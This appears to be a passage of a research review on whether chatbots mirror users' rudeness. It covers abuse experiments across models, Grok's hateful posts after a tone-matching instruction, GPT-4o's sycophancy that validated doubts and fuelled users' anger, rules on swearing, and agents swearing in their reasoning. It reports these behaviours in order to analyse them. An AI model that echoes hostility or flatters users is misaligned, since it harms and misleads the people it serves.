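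Even a clear rise in ChatGPT's rudeness could have two causes. Tantucci and Culpeper attribute it to accumulated hostility, which they say gradually overcomes the model's restraint. But the human disputes also escalated, so ChatGPT was answering ruder lines in later turns. Their analysis includes the turn number but not the rudeness of the line ChatGPT was answering. They could have separated the two causes by showing ChatGPT a late insult without the preceding quarrel.

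The study sampled five disputes and one chatbot. The analysis accounts for a human and ChatGPT sometimes answering the same turn, but not for differences between whole disputes. One unusually vicious dispute could therefore strongly influence the results, and the intervals are probably too narrow.

### The "AI moral dilemma"

Tantucci and Culpeper conclude from the disputes that developers have conflicting aims for language models. Developers build the models to imitate human conversation, in which people tend to return rudeness, but also train them to be civil. A model that imitates people faithfully will therefore sometimes be uncivil. Tantucci and Culpeper call this conflict the AI moral dilemma and think it has no clear solution, partly because standards of acceptable behaviour vary between cultures and situations. In Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*,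 Tantucci says that escalation by a chatbot can overrule "the very moral safeguards designed to prevent this".

This is partly right. Prediction and post-training can favor different responses, and the continuation tests show that post-training doesn't remove the influence of a toxic prompt. But people respond to insults in many ways, and a model's training text also includes many examples of patient receptionists and tactful diplomats. A developer who trains a model to behave like them is choosing which humans it should resemble. Developers also don't need a universal standard of manners to stop a chatbot from threatening to damage a user's car.

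The disputes are also a poor test of whether safeguards fail. A rule against abusing users can still allow a chatbot to write abusive characters, which novelists may need for a scene such as a pub fight. Some developers may also want to restrict such dialogue, but that is a separate decision about content. A chatbot that became abusive toward its own user after enough provocation would be strong evidence for the dilemma.

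Desmarais, in the Euronews article *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, quotes a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson. The spokesperson said that the conversations came from GPT-4o, which is no longer available, and that the company had since updated its default systems and improved reliability in long conversations. It is therefore reasonable not to apply the study's numbers to current chatbots. But the article gives no results for a newer model on the same disputes, so the reply doesn't show that later versions would respond differently.

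### Asking ChatGPT a rude question

ChatGPT behaves differently when it answers for itself. Quan and Chen (2025), in *Human–computer pragmatics trialled*, asked it 200 questions at four levels of politeness. The less polite questions got shorter, less positive answers. Tantucci and Culpeper summarise the result as reduced engagement rather than clear impoliteness.

Quan and Chen compare this with how people react when somebody treats them badly. That is one possibility, but curt questions are often short, and language models tend to match the length of what they read. ChatGPT may therefore have matched the questions' length rather than their rudeness. A less positive answer may also just lack an opening such as "Great question!"

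The effect on length does not seem to be general. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study in which Elsweiler and colleagues simulated 18,000 conversations about cooking with three open models. Impolite users in that study received wordy answers that conveyed information less efficiently.

Mehta and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in English, Hindi and Spanish. They varied the politeness of both the prompt and the earlier conversation, and collected 22,500 replies. Polite prompts raised the average quality score by up to 11%, but the effect differed between languages and models. Llama 3 was the most sensitive to tone, and rudeness affected GPT-4o Mini less. The quality score combines toxicity with seven other measures, such as clarity and depth, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a ruder reply. A rude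 prompt can also change how many questions a model gets right. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) found that accuracy differed between tones by less than 2% for ChatGPT-4o but by 11.1% for the smaller ChatGPT-5-nano. That study used multiple-choice questions, so its results don't show whether rude prompts led to ruder replies.

Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, argues that GPT-4 does the opposite of mirroring. Bardol asked the model 52 questions in neutral, positive and negative wording. He reports an "emotional rebound", in which only about 14% of answers to negatively worded prompts were negative, while 58% were neutral and 28% positive.

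Those percentages actually describe all 156 answers. For the 52 negatively worded prompts, the paper's table implies 6 negative answers and 18 positive ones, but its text gives 14 negative answers. Only 14 fits the reported total of 21 negative answers, since subtracting the 7 from the other two wordings leaves 14. The same subtraction for positive answers leaves 10 instead of 18. GPT-4 therefore probably gave negative answers to 27% of the negatively worded prompts and 12% of the neutral ones, a modest shift towards the user's wording with little sign of a rebound.

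Bardol's experiment mostly measured whether GPT-4 went along with the user's opinion, which has little to do with hostility. A typical negative prompt said it was "dubious" that coffee improves concentration and invited GPT-4 to agree, which is sceptical but not rude. GPT-4 also rated its own answers, and its instructions defined a negative answer as one that took a negative position on the question, so even a cheerful "No, it doesn't" would count as negative.

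### Hostile users in the field

Users rarely abuse chatbots directly, so experimenters usually have to write the abuse themselves. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) estimate that users mistreated the assistant in 0.90% of their messages in the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M. That figure includes jailbreaks and sexual pressure as well as insults and threats, so insults alone must be rarer.

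In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied real hostility by recruiting people who had recently posted toxic comments on Reddit. The 893 participants came from seven communities, and those outside the control group talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's models. Some hostility appeared in 21% of the conversations analysed, but the chatbots typically replied calmly. The share of conversations with hostility depended on the chatbot's approach and was as low as 11% for some approaches.

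Foote and colleagues had instructed these chatbots to encourage people to reconsider their behaviour, using methods such as telling stories or prompting reflection. Before the experiment, team members played difficult users and adjusted the instructions based on what they saw. Such instructions favour calm replies, so the results show that real insults need not draw a chatbot with this role into a quarrel. They provide little evidence of how the same model behaves without such instructions.

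### Five messages of rising abuse

*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent direct test and covers eight models available in July 2026. Each conversation began with a neutral request for help with code, facts, planning or writing. The next four messages moved from frustration to an insult, then to personal abuse and finally to sustained abuse, while the task itself remained harmless. Each model had 48 of these conversations, half in English and half in Chinese. The researchers added no system prompt.

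The table gives the percentage of each model's final replies that showed each behavior. A reply can count in more than one column, but not in both of the first two.

| Model | Ended the exchange for good | Stepped back but left a way to resume | Did some work on the task | Objected to the user's treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 29 | 92 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 6 | 79 | 75 |
| Qwen3 Max | 27 | 35 | 33 | 38 |
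| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 23 | 25 | 23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21 | 25 | 23 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65 | 17 | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 88 | 15 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 25 | 13 | 0 |

Three other language models assigned these labels by majority vote. Their labels matched those of human coders fairly well for replies that ended the exchange, but less well for replies that only stepped back, so the second column is less reliable.

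Grok 4.5 usually kept working on the task and often objected to the abuse. Claude Fable 5 almost always objected and offered to continue later, but seldom did any work in that reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended half of the exchanges, typically with a short notice such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here", and never commented on the user's tone. Its short replies resemble the shorter answers that Quan and Chen got from ChatGPT. These results cover only what the models wrote, and the researchers didn't test whether an app would have closed the conversation.

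None of the 384 replies to the first, second or third message in these conversations ended the exchange. Four replies to the fourth message did, as did 62 replies to the fifth. As in the car park disputes, the messages became nastier as the history of abuse grew, so the timing can't show which mattered.

Guey and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison in which users stayed frustrated but never insulted the model. On the tasks that both groups shared, 1 of 64 exchanges ended permanently, compared with 11 of 96 when the abuse escalated. Personal insults may therefore have an effect beyond that of repeated complaints. But the messages also differed in other ways, so the researchers treat the comparison as only descriptive.

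The experiment's labels do not record whether a model insulted the user back, which is an important gap for studying mirroring. "I'll help, but please stop insulting me" and "I'll help, but not while you're behaving like a spoilt child" would both count as objecting to the treatment and remaining available. The results therefore show that several models withdrew or kept working under abuse, but not that every reply was civil.

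*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines losing composure under criticism as either collapsing into self-reproach or turning contemptuous, sarcastic or insulting towards the user. Calmly setting a boundary does not count. Guey and colleagues published all their models' replies, so other researchers could use the hostile half of this definition to label them without rerunning the experiment.

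## Instructions to match the user's tone, and rules on swearing

Guey and colleagues verbally abused eight models without giving them a system prompt. Most people use chatbots with one, and some operators include an instruction to talk the way the user talks. This reinforces what language models already tend to do.

Post-training teaches models to stay civil and to follow the operator's instructions. If the system prompt includes the instruction "match the user's tone" and the user writes "you useless piece of shit", a calm answer doesn't follow the instruction. Training to follow instructions then favours the rude reply that civility training had made unlikely.

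The instruction also leaves open which aspects of the user's tone to match, such as how brief, formal, crude or angry they are. A chatbot with this instruction could respond in several ways to a user who writes, "You cut my last job, you useless piece of shit. Put it back."

| What the chatbot matches | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Bluntness | "It's back. Second paragraph." |
| Crude language | "Shit, my mistake, it's back in." |
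| Anger at the chatbot | "It's back. I really am a useless piece of shit." |
| Anger at the other speaker | "It's back, you lazy shit." |

All four replies follow the instruction. The last two both copy the user's anger, but one shares it while the other directs it at the user. If the user is angry at a former boss, for example, sharing the anger means insulting the boss, which may delight the user. An operator who wants only short, informal replies would do better to ask for those directly.

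### Grok's sixteen hours

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code behind the version of Grok that answers posts on X and accidentally restored a set of old instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that Grok then praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, and the company apologised late that Friday.

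The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced the technical part of the apology. As Willison (2025) quotes it, xAI looked for the cause with "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see whether a behaviour depends on it, and here the parts were lines of the instructions. xAI blamed three of them:

- The first told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct".
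- The second read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The third told Grok to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases to give an engaging answer, and to reinforce any leanings users had already brought out, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". The company singled out the instruction about tone, which it said made Grok prioritize sticking to the earlier posts in a thread over answering responsibly or refusing.

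The instruction to match a post's tone meant that Grok should answer hateful posts with hatred. It probably seemed harmless to whoever wrote it, since it also covered the post's language, and nearly everyone wants a bot to answer Spanish posts in Spanish. Tay's "repeat after me" function worked only when a user typed the command, but this instruction applied to every post Grok answered. Even a polite user could get a hateful reply in a hateful thread.

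Mirroring is unlikely to explain everything Grok wrote. The line about political correctness encouraged it to offend people regardless of the thread's tone, and Engadget reported that some replies contained unprompted Nazi references. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes obedience more than mirroring. Grok also picked up opinions along with tone. A bot that joins in an attack on Jews is agreeing with the earlier posters, as DialoGPT did with offensive comments on Reddit, and it may be friendly to them.

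xAI's statement gives no figures for its tests, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed. Running each line alone, on both hateful and civil threads, would help to separate the causes. If the line about giving offence produced hateful replies equally often in both, its effect would not be mirroring. The lines may also have worked together, with one telling Grok to follow the thread and another removing its reluctance to do so.

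Blaming three stray lines is also convenient for the company that trained the model. A model with firmer post-training might have matched a thread's informal tone and still refused to praise Hitler. The Grok account later replied to a user that a bug had made it "an unwitting echo for extremist posts". This reply adds no evidence, since a chatbot has no record of why it wrote an earlier post and can repeat its maker's explanation.

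xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the system, and that it would publish Grok's new system prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### ChatGPT and the user's "vibe"

A little over two months earlier, OpenAI had removed a similar instruction from ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model praise almost anything users said. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began to restore the previous model the next day.

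Willison (2025) compared the system prompts from before and after the change, which the user @elder_plinius had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone over the course of the conversation and to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking". The new one told it to "engage warmly yet honestly", avoid flattery and maintain professionalism.

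Willison later added that OpenAI had said the old phrase was not the cause. Other observers told him it had been in the prompt for much longer, and the new prompt was a stopgap while the company restored the old model. The comparison had suggested that the phrase was to blame, and an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had written that the company launched the update with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects".

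On 2 May, OpenAI blamed training. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the reward signals that score a model's answers during post-training. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

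OpenAI's denial is plausible, because an instruction that was there all along can't by itself explain a sudden change. But the instruction could have had a stronger effect on the new model than on the old one, since a model trained harder to please might respond to "match the user's vibe" by agreeing more. OpenAI says the new prompt reduced much of the harm, but that prompt both dropped the phrase and added a rule against flattery, so it is unclear which change helped. Testing the new model with only the "vibe" sentence removed would have isolated its effect. Even if the phrase had nothing to do with the flattery, it may have made ChatGPT copy its users' tone more closely, which OpenAI's denial didn't address.

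According to the company, the update made the chatbot try to please people by flattering them, but also by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". For example, it might tell a user who is furious with her sister that the sister is selfish and deserves to be told off. This would make the quarrel worse, but a test that counted insults to users would miss this because the chatbot takes the user's side and says nothing rude to her. A chatbot can be sycophantic in this way in either a calm or a furious tone.

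OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. They did not test for sycophancy, and the company's research on mirroring was not yet part of the release process. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but trials with a small number of users went well and OpenAI released it. In an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised a choice of default personalities, since a single one could not suit 500 million weekly users.

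### What the published rules permit

Developers also publish rules on swearing and style. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chatbot and a constitution, a longer statement of principles that it uses in training. xAI publishes some of Grok's system prompts.

| Document | Version | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | February 2025 | "avoid swearing", unless the context implies otherwise |
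| Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No cursing unless the user asks for it or curses too, and reluctantly even then |
| Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | No cursing unless the user asks for it or curses "a lot", and sparingly even then |
| xAI's system prompt for Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | No restrictions on offensive content unless other instructions add them |
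| Anthropic's constitution | January 2026 | Users can ask for crude language or profanity |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | October 2026 | Style adapts to what people prefer |

Anthropic's two system prompts come closest to a rule of mirroring, because they let Claude swear if the user does. The later version raised the threshold, so a single "Oh shit" from the user would no longer be enough. Neither version distinguishes a user who swears cheerfully from one who swears at Claude. But the permission to swear doesn't extend to insults, and a reply such as "Shit, my mistake, it's back in" would satisfy the rule with either user. Under the constitution, swearing depends on the user's request, and Claude's character should stay the same when its tone changes.

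xAI's rule for Grok 4.1 doesn't depend on the user's manner at all. A chatbot that followed it could swear at everyone or at no one. It also does nothing to restrain whatever tendency the model already has to match a foul-mouthed user.

OpenAI's Model Spec of 12 February 2025 classes its advice against swearing as a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in the document, which users can override implicitly (OpenAI, 2025). For example, a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate implies that swearing is fine. The Spec also lets "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history" override guidelines, so a user's habit of swearing could override the advice even without such a request.

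OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. That version organises the rules around five values, including care for people. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of the detailed guidance on style, and that the model should now adapt its style to what people prefer. The model should still approach questions objectively. Users can ask it to argue for a particular view, but it should not adopt one merely because it thinks they want to hear it. A user's manner can therefore change the chatbot's style without any request, but a change of opinion needs an explicit one, which is close to the distinction between mirroring and sycophancy.

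Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the new version also has a default about following social norms. That default could stop a chatbot from swearing in a draft for a user's employer, however the user talks to it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that guidelines remain weak defaults that context can override. He objects that OpenAI removed passages on kindness and loving humanity as part of the "style guidance", because he does not think these are matters of style. This matters for hostility because, if kindness is only a style and style follows the user's preferences, a user who enjoys cruelty has some claim to a cruel chatbot. The Spec's values of care and minimising harm should count against that, but they leave more to the model's judgement than a plain rule would.

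The new text's approach to anger is the opposite of the GPT-4o update's. In one of its examples, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user think it over, but it should not decide for them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so these rules are better evidence of the company's intentions than of ChatGPT's actual behavior.

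### ChatGPT swears first

In August 2026 some users reported that ChatGPT had started to swear before they did. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes its author Graham Barlow's chat with ChatGPT about the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen*. Barlow had written things like "God damn", and ChatGPT then used the f-word to stress how awful a character's actions were. His colleagues had noticed similar replies, and he quickly found two Reddit threads about them. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) reported complaints about unprovoked swearing in ordinary conversations. The swearing coincided with free users' move to a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI had not confirmed a connection.

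Barlow suspected that the swearing came from the Model Spec, which OpenAI had updated that week and which allowed context to override the guideline against swearing. But the guideline and its pirate example had been in the Spec since at least February 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists the main changes of 18 August, which include rules about teenagers and false premises in users' questions but nothing about profanity. Some smaller edits went unlisted, but the rule Barlow quoted was at least eighteen months old, so it can't explain why the swearing started that summer.

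Simple mirroring doesn't explain it either, since ChatGPT used a stronger word than Barlow had. It may have picked up his casual, heated manner and exaggerated it, much as Mistral's models put emoji in half their imitations of people who rarely used any. Or OpenAI may have made ChatGPT more casual with everybody, which wouldn't count as mirroring. Barlow notes that the company had described recent updates as making ChatGPT "more conversational" and better at adapting its tone to context.

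The reports are not enough to settle this, because people post about the conversations that surprise them and nobody counted the rest. They also describe profanity rather than hostility. In Barlow's case, ChatGPT was condemning a fictional character he also disliked, and he enjoyed it.

### Models that swear at their own mistakes

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, found swearing in text that most users never see. It searched AI agents' messages and the reasoning they write out as they work through a task, but not the commands they ran or the results they got back.

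Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) covers 2,655 runs by a model from the company Thinking Machines, each one attempt at one task. The model wrote "fuck" in 50 runs, 48 of which took at least 200 steps. In one, its jobs kept stopping while it was modelling a crack in silicon. After tracing the fault to its own clean-up command, it swore and wrote "I KILLED IT MYSELF". It also swore when it seemed to have made a breakthrough, as in "HOLY SHIT. FINALLY I UNDERSTAND THE TASK."

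Five days later, Vals AI's *Who Else Gives a F*ck?* (2026) extended the search to 102 models and 200,353 runs. Only 14 of the models swore. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro swore most often, in 8.2% of its runs, and its usual swear word was "wtf". On a benchmark where agents must rebuild a program without seeing its code, the model swore in 133 of 198 runs, often just after a check had failed.

The swearing followed events in the task, so it isn't mirroring of a user. It was usually aimed at a bug or the model's own mistake. Models other than Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck" in 33 runs that Vals graded, but never in a message, so a model can evidently swear in its notes without swearing in its messages.

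The models did copy themselves, however, as a chatbot can copy its own earlier insults. While trying to calculate an asteroid's orbit, Inkling 2 Small wrote a single reply of more than 500,000 characters that repeated the same few sentences and used some form of "fuck" 158 times. Two runaway runs account for 241 of its 316 uses of the word. Self-copying explains this repetition, but it doesn't explain why the model first swore.

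Training seems to have a large effect on how often a model swears. MiMo V2.6 Pro swore in 19 of its 198 runs on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of work at the command line, while its predecessor, V2.5 Pro, swore in none of 198. Both ran the same benchmark, so the wording of the tasks can't explain the difference. The company Fireworks trained Ember-1, a version of Kimi K3, to reach the same results with about 40% less reasoning. Ember-1 swore in 1.8% of its runs and Kimi K3 in 0.5%.

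All 14 models that swore came out on or after 16 July 2026. Vals also had plenty of reasoning from 21 older models, none of which swore in 38,080 runs. *Sweary AI* (Wilton, 2026) reports Vals's explanation that developers train newer models on longer tasks, where swearing is more common. Such training may reward an agent for finishing the job without penalising coarse language in its notes. But length can't fully explain the swearing, because Inkling 2 Small swore mainly in the second half of its runs, while 24 of the 35 steps in which MiMo V2.6 Pro wrote "fuck" came in the first half.

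Vals says that swearing doesn't predict failure, but its figures don't clearly support this. Of the 48 graded runs in which Inkling 2 Small wrote "fuck", 46 (96%) failed, compared with about 75% of all its graded runs. Runs with swearing were more likely to fail, perhaps only because long runs are harder. Swearing would still be of little use for detecting failure, since 96% of failed runs contained none.

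The benchmarks use technical and professional tasks, so they don't show what the notes would look like if an angry user had caused the trouble. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same failing task twice, once with polite instructions and once with abusive ones, then comparing its notes and messages.

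## How people react when a chatbot matches or resists their tone

Barlow enjoyed it when ChatGPT swore along with him, but other users might not. Researchers have mostly tested how people respond to the matching of harmless features such as pace, dialect and formality. Fewer studies have compared ways of answering an abusive user, and nearly all of them are older than today's language models.

### Matching an ordinary manner

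Some people trust a machine more when it talks as they do. In *An End-to-End Conversational Style Matching Agent*, Hoegen, Aneja and colleagues (2019) built a voice agent that could adapt its wording and speech to the user's style. Thirty people talked to it for 15 to 20 minutes each. The researchers distinguished "high involvement" speakers, who talk fast with few pauses, from "high consideration" speakers, who talk more slowly and leave the other person room. The high consideration speakers found the agent more trustworthy when it matched their style, while the high involvement speakers were indifferent. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect among the high involvement speakers.

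People can also care whether a chatbot's register suits its role, regardless of whether it matches their own. *Chatbots Language Design* (2022), by Chaves, Egbert and colleagues, compared parallel versions of conversations with a tourist assistant that had similar content but different registers. Register strongly predicted which version people found more appropriate and credible. But the study tested which register suits a tourist assistant, and that may differ from the user's own, just as hotel guests who use slang do not necessarily want it from the receptionist.

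A larger and more recent experiment, *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025), found that matching can backfire. In it, 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang answered questions with suggestions from a language model. The model wrote either in standard American English or in the participant's own variety. Both groups relied more on the standard version, and speakers of African American English also trusted it more and preferred it. However, speakers of queer slang felt more strongly that they were dealing with somebody when the model used their slang.

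This fits Giles and Ogay's warning about professors who suddenly turn colloquial. However, the model matched the style of the participant's group, not the participant's own messages. Someone who has just typed "Oh shit, you cut my last job, haha" gives the chatbot a better reason to be casual than group membership does.

Friendly swearing seems to do little harm or good. In *How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?*, Shippy, Zhang and Fitter (2025) showed people robots that made a mistake and then said nothing, acknowledged it politely or acknowledged it with a curse. They tested 76 students and 98 other Americans using videos, and 52 people in person on a campus. Acknowledging the mistake usually improved people's opinion of the robot, but adding a curse made few significant differences.

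On that evidence, many American users would react about as well to "Shit, my mistake, it's back in" as to "Sorry, it's back in". The samples were too small to rule out modest differences. The robots cursed at their own errors, so the results don't extend to a machine that curses at its user, and they don't show whether people like a machine's cursing better when they have sworn first.

### Gentle, evasive and hostile replies

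Before language models became common, chatbots differed widely in how they answered abuse. For *#MeToo Alexa* (2018), Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser sent sexual comments, insults and demands to commercial voice assistants, rule-based chatbots and systems trained on data. The commercial assistants mostly avoided answering, and the rule-based bots often deflected. The trained systems were often incoherent. Some of their replies could be read as flirting, and others were aggressive in return.

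The researchers had trained one of those systems themselves, on data they had cleaned. It still gave inappropriate replies, so they concluded that bad data was not the cause. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a filter for offensive text can miss sarcasm and innuendo, and an incoherent answer to a sexual demand may look flirtatious by accident.

In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019), Cercas Curry and Rieser asked crowd workers to rate how appropriate chatbots' replies to abuse were. Polite refusal consistently scored well, while ratings of some other strategies depended on the rater's age and the severity of the abuse. Most systems that had learned from data scored below the commercial and rule-based ones. However, the raters were judging other people's exchanges, and a reply that seems dignified to an onlooker may infuriate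 the person who provoked it.

In *Empathy Is All You Need*, Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) assigned 98 participants to insult, threaten or swear at voice agents. Each participant dealt in turn with an agent that avoided the abuse, one that responded with empathy and one that counterattacked, and reported feelings of anger, guilt and shame after each session. The researchers chose these emotions because earlier work had linked them to whether people stay aggressive.

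Participants felt less angry and more guilty with the empathetic agent than with the one that avoided the abuse or the one that hit back. The comparison with avoidance is more useful to developers, because many of them use stock evasions and few are considering a chatbot that hits back.

The participants had no grievance of their own, since the researchers had told them what kind of abuse to deliver. Insulting a sympathetic voice on instruction may be more embarrassing than swearing at a chatbot that has just ruined a job application. Making users feel guilty is also an odd aim when they have a legitimate complaint. A reply such as "That hurts, but I understand you're upset" might score well on Chin and colleagues' measures even if the chatbot still leaves the user's last job out of the application letter.

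### Whether a retort ends the quarrel

In *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) measured what people do after a chatbot responds to their offensive remarks, which feelings reported after a session don't show. They varied how a social chatbot answered real users who had offended it and recorded whether each user offended again, how many turns passed before that happened and how long the conversation lasted.

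Empathetic replies again worked better than generic avoidance and better than countering the user. With the kind of avoidance that commercial assistants used, 92% of users offended again, compared with 43% under the best strategy. Empathy does not explain the whole drop, because the researchers found that changing the subject and using the person's name also helped.

Recording the length of the conversation was sensible, because a low rate of repeat offences can mean either that a reply calmed people or that it made them leave. The advice to change the subject suits a chatbot that people talk to for fun better than one they need for a task. For example, a question about music will not calm someone who wants a missing job put back in a letter.

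The countering replies in this experiment were closer to a telling-off than to an insult, so they are weak evidence of how users would react to being called "you lazy shit". No published experiment seems to have compared how angry users behave when a present-day language model insults them back and when it stays calm. Predictions about their behaviour therefore rest partly on analogy with human quarrels.

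In Culpeper and Tantucci's balance-sheet analogy, a retort could settle the score and end the matter, yet the disputes over parking and driving escalated. This may be because the two sides can disagree about who owes whom. A user who swears at a chatbot for making a mistake may think "you useless piece of shit" makes them even, and see any insult in return as a new offence.

Sarcasm might escalate a conversation less than open insults do, since people in those disputes answered implied insults more mildly. But they were answering other people rather than a chatbot, and a milder answer doesn't mean the remark hurt less.

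In *A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions in a Competitive Game* (Roth, Reig and colleagues, 2019), 40 people played a strategy game against a humanoid robot that made either encouraging or discouraging comments. People played less rationally against the discouraging robot and thought worse of it. The robot spoke first and the players had not been rude, so the experiment shows that a machine's hostility can have bad effects even when it isn't mirroring anyone.

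Angry customers may also want less of a personality from a chatbot. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) combined records from a telecommunications company with four experiments. A more humanlike chatbot left customers less satisfied if they arrived angry, but had no such effect on other customers. The researchers attribute this to humanlike chatbots raising expectations of competence that they then fail to meet. A chatbot that swears back would seem very humanlike, but the study did not test this.

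A calm chatbot can keep a conversation civil without changing how its user treats people afterwards. Foote and colleagues' field experiment with people who had posted toxic comments on Reddit comes closest to testing the gentle approach with language models. Many participants talked to the chatbots in good faith, and some expressed remorse. Over the following month, however, their toxic behaviour did not differ significantly from the control group's.

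### Fewer fixes for users who swear

Searchable's figures seem to show that insulting a chatbot also gets worse results. 葉 reported that chatbots resolved the problem in 24% of cases when users were insulting and in 35% of cases otherwise. 24 Канал, quoting two Searchable employees, gave different numbers:

| Type of complaint | Resolved by the end (%) | Left uncorrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With swearing | 31 | 35 |
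| Calm and clear | 41 | 24 |

The figures 24 and 35 appear in both accounts with opposite meanings. The most likely explanation is that 葉 mistook the failure rates for success rates and assigned each to the wrong group. The version with the quotation is more detailed and probably right. In both accounts, users who swore did worse by 10 or 11 percentage points.

Chatbots may give worse answers in rude conversations because of the rudeness, or because the problems are harder. Press coverage often favors the first explanation. The headline of *Stop swearing at ChatGPT* (Caddy, 2026), for example, suggests that being rude "could be making its answers worse". But people may rephrase a request politely after it fails once and start to swear after it fails five times. By then the conversation consists mostly of requests the chatbot can't handle.

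In an invented example, a chatbot fixes 51% of easy problems and 21% of hard ones, regardless of the user's tone. Users swear more over hard problems.

| Complaints | Easy problems fixed | Hard problems fixed | All problems fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 with swearing | 51 of 100 | 42 of 200 | 93 (31%) |
| 300 calm | 102 of 200 | 21 of 100 | 123 (41%) |

The totals reproduce Searchable's resolution rates exactly, although swearing has no effect on this chatbot at all.

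Another difficulty is that the calm complaints in the comparison group were also clear. "The second paragraph leaves out my last job" specifies what to fix, unlike "you useless piece of shit." A user who wrote both might do as well as a polite one. Searchable's advice, as NEWStalk 870 reports it, is mostly about information. It recommends saying exactly what went wrong, getting to the point, skipping any preamble, polite or rude, and starting a new chat when the old one stops making progress.

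Tone may still have some effect, as Mehta and colleagues' experiment suggests. In Guey and colleagues' study, several models also stopped working on the task under sustained abuse, but a single "for fuck's sake" is much milder. Searchable could measure the effect in ordinary use by comparing users who swore with users who didn't, where both groups complained about the same error equally clearly and after the same number of failed attempts.

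### Leaving the conversation

A chatbot can also end the conversation. In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models this ability in its consumer chat apps. The company's announcement, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), describes it as a last resort for when several attempts to redirect the user have failed and a productive exchange no longer seems possible. Claude may also end a chat if the user asks it to. Anthropic directs it not to end a chat when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

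Anthropic's main stated reason is the model's possible welfare. The company is "highly uncertain" whether Claude has any moral status, but wants to take easy precautions in case it does. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4, the model strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks and showed a pattern of "apparent distress" when users sought harmful content. It tended to end simulated conversations of this kind when it could. Anthropic also sees some relevance to alignment and safeguards.

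Much of this evidence concerns what users request rather than how rude they are. Anthropic's examples are requests for sexual content involving minors and for information that would enable terrorism or large-scale violence, and a user could make either request politely. An ordinary insult was unlikely to trigger the feature. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that Claude kept chatting when a reporter tried to provoke it.

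When Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send more messages in it but can immediately start a new one, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. This barely punishes the user, but it may help repair the exchange. Neither a new chat nor a branch that starts before the insults contains them, so a user who returns to the original request leaves the chatbot no earlier hostility to mirror.

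When a chatbot ends a conversation, some users may cool off, while others may take it as a final insult or try to make it happen again for fun. Goa (2026) notes in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude ends conversations or what users do afterwards.

### A rule against cruelty to Claude

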